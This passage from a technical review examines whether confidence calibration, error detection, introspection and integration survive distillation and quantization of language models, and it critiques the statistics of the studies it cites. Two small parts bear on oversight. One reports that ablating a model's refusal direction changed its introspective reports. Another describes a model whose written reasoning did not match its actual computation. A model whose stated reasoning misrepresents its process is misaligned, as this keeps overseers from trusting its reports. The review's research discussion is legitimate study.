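Zhang and colleagues formalize the argument in three steps. First, the student can't reproduce the teacher's chance of success exactly, because that depends on extra information that isn't in the question. This alone would not make the student overconfident, since the best guess in their proof is the student's own success rate. Second, the choice of extra information creates the bias. Developers supply correct solutions and good demonstrations, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student will, and its average confidence is too high for the student. Third, the extra information concentrates the teacher's probabilities,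 which pushes the student to become more certain in its wording and reasoning as well.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with science questions and tasks that require calling software tools. They used two existing training methods of this kind, SDFT and SDPO. Each cell gives mean stated confidence, followed by the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
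|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science | 0.90, 59 points | 0.97, 48 points | 0.94, 13 points |
| Qwen3, tools | 0.97, 32 points | 1.00, 32 points | 0.97, 31 points |
| Olmo 3, science | 0.83, 49 points | 0.88, 43 points | 0.95, 32 points |
| Olmo 3, tools | 0.91, 37 points | 0.98, 31 points | 0.99, 31 points |

Confidence rose in all eight cases, as the argument implies. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank every time, although they write that it expanded. The decrease was slight for Qwen3 on tools. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3's accuracy from 31% to 49%, a larger increase than in its confidence. The models were already extremely overconfident, and confidence had little room to rise above 0.97 and widen the gap.

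A comparison with GRPO also weakens the claim that the well-informed teacher causes the overconfidence. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and uses no such teacher, yet in three of the four settings the GRPO model had a higher ECE than the SDPO model (for example, 0.35 against 0.29 for Olmo 3 on science). So training for accuracy can leave a model at least as overconfident even without a teacher that has seen the solution.

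The better evidence of harm is that some models stopped varying their confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3 on tools, this fell from 0.40 to 0.09 under SDFT because the model stated a confidence near 1 almost every time. The measure rose in two of the other three settings, so the result wasn't general.

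### Training on the student's own success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the teacher's help with the answer but replaces its confidence:

1. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the answers. Eight attempts were enough in their tests.
2. The share of right answers becomes the target. If five of eight attempts succeed, it is 0.625.
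3. They write this number over the stated confidence in the student's text, and over the confidence in the material the teacher sees.
4. Training then proceeds as before.

The loss on the reasoning barely changes, so the student can still learn from the teacher how to solve problems. On tool use, the remedy lowered Qwen3's mean confidence from 1.00 with plain SDFT to 0.70, while accuracy rose from 68% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between confidence and accuracy was then less than one point. But ECE was still 0.23, so the model remained too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others, and the two errors cancelled in the average. On science questions with SDFT, the corrected Qwen3 was underconfident by 12 points. ECE fell in all eight comparisons, though in one only from 0.16 to 0.14.

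Some of the benefit carried over to new material. When the student was trained on tools and tested on chemistry, its ECE was 0.36 with the remedy and 0.60 without it. The student may have learned to monitor its own answers, or to recognise features that make a question hard for it. Calibration scores can't distinguish these two explanations, because both would lead the student to state lower confidence on the same questions.

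### Smaller students and longer tasks

Zhang and colleagues used students the same size as their teachers, so their results don't show what happens when a large model is distilled into a smaller one. They did repeat SDFT on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each taught by itself, and mean confidence ended near 1 at every size. A smaller model that is just as confident but less accurate has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

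The remedy doesn't require the teacher and student to be the same network, so a developer could use it with a large teacher and a small student. The confidence targets would come from the student's own attempts, so the teacher's greater knowledge would no longer affect the student's stated confidence.

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Lin and colleagues conclude that calibration transfer to smaller students "remains largely untested". They reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents and found none that measured whether a student's confidence in completing a whole task matched how often it succeeded in its own attempts. They do cite work on transferring a teacher's confidence in single answers or turns to a student.

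Lin and colleagues give two reasons why a teacher's calibration may not transfer to its student. A small mistake early in a task puts the student in a situation the teacher would rarely have reached, and the teacher's confidence was calibrated on the situations it did reach. The student is also less able to recover from mistakes, so confidence that suits the teacher is too optimistic for the student even in the same situation. Training on the student's own attempts might reduce the first problem, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this.

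A student could match its teacher's calibration at every step and still have a very different chance of finishing a task, so checking each step separately is not enough. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, states a confidence of 0.95 at each, and is right on 95% of them. If the errors are independent, it completes about 60% of tasks without a mistake. If the errors all fall in the same few tasks, it completes 95%, and if no task contains more than one error, it completes 50%.

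A comparison of whole-task confidence also needs a simple baseline. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer 300 questions by searching for documents, and asked it at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. Its calibration error was 0.125. A statistical model fitted to other runs, using only the step number, had an error of 0.046. A small student could therefore appear to have inherited its teacher's calibration even if its stated confidence is less informative than an estimate based only on the step number.

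## Testing whether the model still tracks its own errors and states

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 can be perfectly calibrated, as the previous section showed, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. A test of self-monitoring has to measure whether the model's confidence, or something in its activations, differs between its right and wrong answers.

### Type-2 AUROC and M-ratio

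The type-2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, three right answers might have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The model that always states 0.65 scores 0.5, which is chance. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model can be badly overconfident and still score 1.

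Compressed models usually get more questions wrong, and this alone can lower their AUROC. Signal detection theory treats each answer as a choice based on noisy evidence. The quantity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for two alternatives, in standard deviations of the noise. A smaller d′ makes answers less accurate and also makes mistakes harder to spot, which lowers AUROC.

Meta-d′ measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on the same scale that d′ uses for the answers themselves. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate them equally well. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. Below 1, confidence reflects only part of that evidence, and above 1, it carries more information than expected from the answers.

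### Sensitivity at 5 bits

Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits per weight. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

| Domain | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.542 | 0.606 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
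| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 1.210 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.436 | 1.352 |

The domains rank in the same order by AUROC at both precisions, but Arts goes from best to worst by M-ratio. Cacioli concludes that rounding preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the M-ratios change because rounding shifts d′ by different amounts in different domains.

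The M-ratio result is weaker than it looks. Only Arts moves relative to the other domains; Science, Geography and History keep their order. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, but the values in his table give −0.2. Both the numerator and the denominator contribute to the change in Arts, where the M-ratio falls from 0.862/0.559 = 1.54 at 16 bits to 0.540/0.891 = 0.61 at 5 bits. The fall in the numerator and the rise in the denominator would each lower the ratio by 37% on their own.

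Noise could explain much of this. Meta-d′ for Arts fell by 0.32 at 5 bits while AUROC rose, although both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That fall is about as large as the uncertainty in such comparisons. When Cacioli compared two versions of the model on Arts, the 90% interval for the difference in meta-d′ was 0.62 wide. M-ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is below 0.5, as it is in three of the eight cases here. And it is unclear what d′ means for open-ended questions, which have no fixed alternatives. At 16 bits, the model answered 70% of Science questions and 65% of Arts questions correctly, yet its d′ was lower for Science.

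AUROC is easier to interpret, but the matching order of the domains is also weak evidence, because History and Geography are only 0.004 apart at 16 bits and the standard error with this many questions is about 0.02. The average AUROC over the four domains was 0.666 at 16 bits and 0.657 at 5 bits, so mild rounding left metacognitive sensitivity roughly unchanged in this one model. Cacioli did not test 4-bit models, where rounding does much more damage to weak features.

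The comparison arose by accident from training the model to be more confident in its right answers about science. The training doubled the gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ did not improve. The gap is therefore a poor substitute for AUROC, because the averages can move apart while the two distributions overlap as much as before.

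### Hard questions and wrong answers

A model can get a high AUROC just because its confidence is higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Suppose it answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second, and gives every answer to the first a confidence of 0.9 and every answer to the second 0.1. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.90, but the one wrong answer to the first question gets the same confidence as the nine right ones. A within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question, would be 0.5.

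Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a milder version of this in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks, ten times per question. A linear probe trained on only one of the benchmarks, TriviaQA, read the hidden state (the activations at one layer) just before the final answer.

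The probe was far better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. On EntityQuestions, which it had not trained on, its ECE for Qwen was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.913 against 0.812, but its within-question AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose among several answers to a question, it did about as well as taking the most common answer. The probe mostly detects whether the model can answer the question, and only weakly detects whether a given answer is wrong.

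Xi and colleagues found a correctness signal in Ministral 3 8B, a pruned and distilled model, so a compressed network can contain one. They did not test the larger model that Ministral came from, so their results don't show how much of the signal compression removed.

Xi and colleagues also showed that training can connect the signal to the confidence a model states. They replaced the stated confidence in Qwen's own answers with the probe's score and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On benchmarks outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Using the model's actual success rate as the target worked less well, even though it was a better estimate of accuracy. They suggest that a student can learn the probe's score because it reflects only what the hidden state encodes, while the success rate includes variation the student can only memorise.

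### Correctness signals in R1's students

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a similar signal in five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They split the models' reasoning at words such as "wait", used another model to mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained small probes on the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. Many of the best probes were linear.

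For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH benchmark. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had not found a general error signal. Probe accuracy was already 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at the end. On mathematics, the signal was generally stronger in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student than in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so size alone didn't determine its strength.

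The students didn't make full use of the signal. Stopping their reasoning as soon as the probe's score was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. A model that used the same information would have stopped earlier by itself.

The study didn't test R1, so it can't show whether the students inherited the signal from it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, also has such a signal, so a model can have one without being distilled from R1. The probe worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But Llama wrote its own short solutions, so the two probes were applied to different texts as well as different networks.

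As with the self-reflection features, a better comparison would also run the student's written reasoning through R1 and the base model. If a probe works equally well on all three models, much of the signal probably comes from the text, since expressions of doubt could reveal a likely mistake to any competent reader. If it works only on the student and R1, it becomes more plausible that the student inherited the signal from R1, though the comparison would still need another reasoning model as a control.

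### Injecting a concept and asking about it

With natural errors, it is hard to know which internal state a model's report should describe. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He then added the vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

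Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the Anthropic models tested. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect anything. The injected vectors also didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions more often.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not be able to infer that state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than from a tendency to say the injected word. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown this last condition directly. He gets indirect evidence by asking the model whether there is a thought before asking what it is, because a tendency to say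 "bread" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

Another of his experiments is closer to error monitoring. He forced an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the word's vector at an earlier point in the text, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word fitted the text. The injection had the most effect on this judgement slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the model detected injected thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through. Compression could damage one of these abilities and spare the other.

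### Signals that fade before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question, so the model could detect the concept only through what it had stored about the earlier text.

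When the model was asked whether it detected an injection, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a transformer could access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token scores as if it were the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

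Some of the effect may come from general uncertainty. Injections barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The same prompt can also affect models differently. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A compressed model might therefore do worse on a prompt because it responds differently to the wording, even if the internal signal is unchanged.

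Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a possible cause of the suppression in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in its later layers, which they call gates, push it towards answering "no". An injected concept activates many weaker features, which reduce the activity of the gates. When they reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In a separate experiment, removing the direction in the activations that leads the model to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

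Given this circuit, quantization noise in the many weak features could largely average out, as it would for a probe that reads many directions. Pruning the layers that contain the gates, however, could make the model answer "yes" whether or not anyone has injected a concept. Neither prediction has been tested yet, but the second is a good reason to measure false positives.

### Size and post-training

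Small models often fail these tests, but they seem to have the capacity to pass them. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to report concepts injected at a single token. Before training, the model succeeded on one of 240 trials. Afterwards, it named 85% of 20 new concepts at the best injection strength, with no false positives in 60 control trials. The control trials vary little, because with nothing injected, trials for different concepts differ only in prompt wording and random sampling.

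A model can learn this task without developing a broader ability to monitor itself. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* (Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, 2026), a version of Gemma 3 27B learned to detect new concepts with 100% accuracy. The training transferred only partially to related tasks, such as saying whether the concept was a living thing or strengthening a concept internally on request. The model may have learned little more than how to recognise unusual activations.

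When a model hasn't been trained specifically to detect injections, the type of post-training affects how well it detects them. Macar and colleagues compared published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, the model claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one. Fine-tuning on only the better answers didn't produce this improvement.

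Training a student on a teacher's written answers is supervised fine-tuning, so on this evidence the student might not acquire the teacher's ability to detect injections unless preference training followed. This is an inference, because Macar and colleagues didn't distil a model that could detect injections. Fonseca Rivera's result shows that supervised training can teach a model to detect injections when the examples include real ones.

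### Eight open models at chance

The largest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. In the main experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the models' reports distinguished 11,216 interventions from matched trials without one at about chance level (AUROC 0.5007). Yet a linear probe at the altered layer detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on the test examples.

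The probe results show that the alteration was still present in the activations, which is unsurprising because later layers build on earlier ones. They don't show that the models had any representation of having been altered. Two other results are more informative. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence in that answer separated real interventions from controls with an AUROC of 0.647. After fine-tuning on such interventions, it correctly classified all 100 injections and all 100 controls. The base model therefore had the information but failed to report the change.

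Ferrara's interventions also differ from Lindsey's in that they disturb the activations without adding a recognisable concept. Lindsey found random vectors harder to detect than concept vectors, even in Opus 4.1, so Ferrara's result doesn't rule out concept detection in these models.

One of the eight, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a distilled student. It lost two-thirds of its intervention trials because its reasoning ran past the 512-token limit, so its score is weak evidence about distillation.

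### A before-and-after test of compression

None of these studies tests introspection in the same model before and after compression. Ferrara keeps quantized and full-precision runs apart because quantization changes the activations he intervenes on, and he doesn't compare the two. An experiment for quantization could combine methods that already exist:

1. Start with a model that detects injections at 16 bits, such as Gemma 3 27B. A model already at chance can't get worse. A trained detector like Fonseca Rivera's would start from a higher rate, but rounding might erase the training itself, since it can undo small recent changes to the weights.
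2. Make versions at 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits with the same method, and add a second method at 4 bits. Running the original in another 16-bit format gives a noise floor.
3. Use the same concepts and prompts for every version, with several wordings of the question.
4. Match the strength of the injections. The same vector may disturb a compressed model more, so the test should use a range of strengths and compare versions at equal effects on the output. It should also include vectors recomputed from each compressed model, in case the concept's direction has moved.
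5. Run as many control trials as injection trials, and repeat the injections with unrelated yes-or-no questions and with random vectors of equal effect.

Including the control trials can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the original model answers "yes" on 20% of injection trials and 0% of controls, and the 4-bit version does so on 30% and 25%. The raw detection rate has risen, but the difference between the two conditions has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5. The experiment also needs about 200 injection trials per version to detect a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% power.

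If a compressed model stops reporting injections, readings from inside it can help to locate the loss:

| Probe detects the injection | Logit lens favours "yes" | Model answers "yes" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The last layers suppress the signal |
| Yes | No | No | The alteration persists, but the model no longer turns it into a judgement |
| No | No | No | The alteration fades before the layer being read |

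Reading the logits directly also takes much less computation than sampling answers, according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. This part of the experiment therefore needs relatively little computation, and it requires no training.

Distillation is harder to test. A student whose width differs from the teacher's needs its own concept vectors, and the best layer for injecting them may be at a different relative depth. The student also needs a control of the same size trained without the teacher. Both should receive the same preference training, because a difference in post-training could look like an effect of distillation. If the student and the control detect injections equally well, the teacher probably contributed little to that ability. Pruned models need an unpruned control with the same further training.

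Detecting an injected concept is an artificial task, so the same models should also answer a set of ordinary questions, each several times. Comparing a probe's within-question AUROC across the models would show whether compression weakened the signal that separates wrong answers from right ones. Researchers could then shift each model's activations along the probe's direction and measure how much its stated confidence changes. This would show whether compression left a signal that the probe can detect but the model no longer uses.

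## Testing whether integration survives

An error signal can only help a model if it reaches the parts of the network that could use it. Integration is the degree to which a system's parts act on one another as a whole, but researchers use the word for at least three different properties. Compression could damage one of these properties without affecting the others.

### Three meanings of integration

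Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, measures integration causally, by finding the cut through a system that least changes how its parts affect one another. The size of that change is φ (phi). If units A and B each copy the other's last state, any cut removes an influence, so φ is above zero. If A affects B but B never affects A, cutting the path from B to A changes nothing, so φ is zero. Calculating φ therefore requires knowing how every physical unit responds to every state of the others.

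By the same reasoning, a feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, has a φ of zero in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a recent version of the theory. But an earlier version, in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), gave one feedforward network a φ of 0.3 bits when none of its elements were firing and 1 bit when all of them were.

In global workspace theory, also a theory of consciousness, information enters a store of limited capacity, which makes it available to many specialised processes by broadcasting it. A test has to show that those processes use what they receive, but it doesn't matter how the system is wired.

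Synergy is a statistical property, the information that two components carry together but neither carries alone. Suppose two bits are random and independent, and the output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either bit alone gives no information about the output, but together they determine it, so the pair has one bit of synergy. If the two bits were always equal and the output copied them, their information would be redundant. Measuring synergy requires only recordings of the components' activity and a formula for dividing up the information.

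*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) proposes four ways to define IIT's integration using synergy. Under IIT's current measure of integration, φ, a system can have synergy but no integration. For example, a gate that computes whether two bits differ has one bit of synergy, but its φ is zero because it is feedforward.

### The unfolding argument

Two systems with identical outputs can differ in integration, in IIT's sense. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact against IIT and other theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure.

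A single unit can track whether it has received an odd number of 1s by flipping its state whenever a 1 arrives. The unit needs a loop because its next state depends on its last one. For sequences of four inputs, one can replace the loop with a chain of three gates, each of which combines the result so far with the next input. The chain has no loop and gives the same answer for all 16 sequences. Doerig and colleagues call this replacement unfolding.

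IIT's proponents agree that unfolding is possible. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out version 3.0 of the theory, includes a strongly integrated network and a feedforward one that behave identically over at least four time steps. Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise φ without changing the outputs, by inserting a highly integrated device into a feedforward network and then adding layers that undo its effect.

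Their argument has four premises:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements, which ultimately rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance which internal workings indicate consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

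If the unfolded system is conscious, IIT is false. If it isn't, no experiment could ever support that claim, so IIT is outside science.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that a conscious system and an unconscious one could behave identically. Other defenders reject the fourth premise. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a defence of IIT which says we can fairly use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing them with a black box. *When philosophical nuance matters* objects that the argument defines a system's function too coarsely, leaving out details of how the network works.

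*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that the original system and its feedforward version match only if they start from the same conditions and run undisturbed. After an intervention, the feedforward version tends to diverge from the original. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to their critics that IIT undermines itself, because if consciousness has no effect on what people report, those reports can't support its axioms.

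Developers can test compression without settling this dispute, because they can inspect and intervene on both the original and compressed networks. Only the second premise matters here. Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's outputs, and networks with any value of φ can produce the same outputs, so even a perfect match would not show that the student kept the teacher's φ.

Distillation doesn't necessarily lower φ. Doerig and colleagues note that unfolding usually makes a network larger, so training a smaller student is unlikely to unfold the original. A transformer also has no loop to unfold within a single pass, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If one calculated φ for this computation, it would be zero for the original model and for every compressed copy. The only loop is between passes, when the token the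 model just produced becomes part of its input.

IIT applies to the physical hardware, not the program. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* argues that a digital computer could in principle do everything a conscious person does without experiencing anything similar, because of how it is physically organised. Quantization changes the values a chip stores but not how its parts are connected, so on this theory it makes little difference. Moving the model to a differently built chip might matter more.

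### Testing whether a workspace does the computing

Doerig and colleagues exempt workspace theory from their argument because a feedforward network can also broadcast. In their example, each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. A transformer's residual stream is similar, but a workspace also needs limited capacity and contents that many processes use.

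In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed to have found something closer to a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes it as reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. They had discussed the findings with one of the Anthropic paper's authors over several rounds, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

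Finding such representations doesn't show what the rest of the network does with them. He and Wu (2026) designed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. They built a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two.

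If the model answers correctly with the workspace on but fails with it off, there are still two possibilities. The first module might send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory. Workspace theory describes this process, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message might already contain the final answer, which the second module just passes on. They call this relay.

He and Wu tell these apart by transplanting a message from another run. Suppose that in the current story Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital, while in the other run's story Bill is in the kitchen with the football. After the transplant, a model that doesn't use the message outputs "room", one that relays it outputs "kitchen", and one that recombines it outputs "hospital".

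They ran four tests on models of this design:

- Switching the workspace off cost 69 to 78 percentage points of accuracy on questions that need both modules, but at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one.
- A transplanted message produced the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without a transplant.
- Restoring only the second module's original memory queries, with the transplanted message still in place, brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the altered queries, with the original message in place, reproduced the transplant's effect equally often. The message therefore works by changing what the second module looks up.
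- In a variant with three receiving modules, one transplanted message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it.

The most relevant result for compression comes from two other models with the same architecture but different training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. But in the transplant test, one model showed relay in 511 of 512 cases, while the other showed recombination in all 512. A student could therefore match its teacher's accuracy and depend just as much on a workspace, but use it only to pass on finished answers.

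Switching a workspace off can also understate its role when the model has another route that compensates. A transplant can detect use that this ablation misses. In two models with a second connection between the modules, switching the workspace off made only 22 and 6 of 512 answers wrong. The transplant still changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, while random noise of matching size changed 3 and 2.

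### Running the protocol on a compressed copy

He and Wu also applied the transplant and the query tests to an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model generates a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Both query tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant changed.

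One could repeat this test on a quantized copy, using the same cases and layers. The transplanted representations should come from the copy's own runs, because a mismatch between the two models' activations could otherwise look like a lost ability. The main comparison is how many answers are ignored, relayed and recombined in each model. If accuracy stays the same but recombined answers give way to relayed ones, the computation has moved. If the transplant mostly produces nonsense, the copy may just be more fragile. Applying a random change of the same size to the representations would help to check this.

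The experiment would need more than 128 cases, because with 128, a fall of up to about 12 percentage points could be chance, treating the two models' results as independent. The test also works on a student of a different width, because it compares answers rather than activations, but one would first have to find the layers where the student looks up the name.

Passing would show that the copy still uses information from one part of its computation in another, but not that the copy has a workspace. One name and one lookup don't amount to a broadcast, so a test for a workspace would also need several later processes that each use the same content differently. The representations that Gurnee and colleagues describe would be a natural place to try this, as He and Wu suggest.

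### Synergy in language models

Synergy is easier to measure in a large model because it doesn't require knowing where a workspace is. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families write 100-token answers to six kinds of prompts. At each token, they recorded the length of every attention head's output vector, or every expert's in the DeepSeek model. They then calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads over time, averaged each measure for each head, and ranked the heads on both. Finally, they subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

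Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' outputs more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on the MATH benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

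These comparisons don't separate the effects of synergy and depth. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may matter more for other reasons. A better control would ablate heads with lower synergy from the same layers.

There is reason to expect synergy to be fragile, though. Suppose noise flips each bit 10% of the time. A majority vote among three redundant copies of a bit is then wrong only 2.8% of the time, while a synergistic output, which depends on whether two bits differ, is wrong 18% of the time. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) likewise concludes that synergistic information collapses under targeted damage while redundant information degrades gradually. Rounding errors and deleted weights could therefore harm synergy more than redundancy, unless the compression method protects it.

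*Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022) suggested using synergy to decide which neurons to prune, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest compressing models while preserving their synergistic parts. But a brief literature search found no study that measures synergy or φ in the same language model before and after pruning or quantization.

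Such a study would have to compare synergy in bits rather than ranks, because the ranking would stay the same if compression halved every head's synergy. If pruning removes mostly redundant heads, the average synergy of the remaining heads can rise without any of them becoming more integrated, so the study should compare the surviving pairs with the same pairs in the original model. The measurement also uses only the length of each head's output vector, so it would miss a change in direction that left the length the same.

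### Training a model to skip its written steps

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of removing a process while keeping the answers. It uses a different kind of distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat. The teacher writes intermediate text before it answers, and the student learns to answer directly. Yu and colleagues collected answers that stayed the same across repeated attempts or reorderings of the input, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model on only the questions and answers.

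| Task and measure | Direct answers before training | With intermediate text | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words, accuracy | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips, accuracy | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint, accuracy | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better, agreement with people | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
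| Grade-school mathematics, accuracy | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The trained model needed only four tokens per case, compared with an average of 2,118 for the judging method. But training on the answers gave no benefit on mathematics.

The discarded steps account for only some of the gains. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter task, filtered the same way, accuracy still rose to 69.5%. On coin flips, the same control left accuracy at 54.5%, so the improvement there depended on answers the model had reached through intermediate text.

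Mathematics may be harder to compress like this because each step depends on the result of the last. When a model writes down a result, every later pass can use it as input, but a model that answers directly has to fit the whole calculation into far fewer passes. Yu and colleagues cite a method that removes the steps gradually during training, which helps a lot but still falls short of written reasoning. Newer methods replace the words with vectors that the model feeds back to itself, and some come close to the accuracy of written reasoning on grade-school mathematics. These methods keep a loop, but one that is harder for people to read.

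Removing the text doesn't prove that the underlying process is gone, because the text may never have described that process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that act like a lookup table, but described its method as ordinary addition with carrying. The process may also continue inside the network without the text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that when placeholders replace the written steps, a model's deeper layers can still encode the missing content, which the logit lens can recover.

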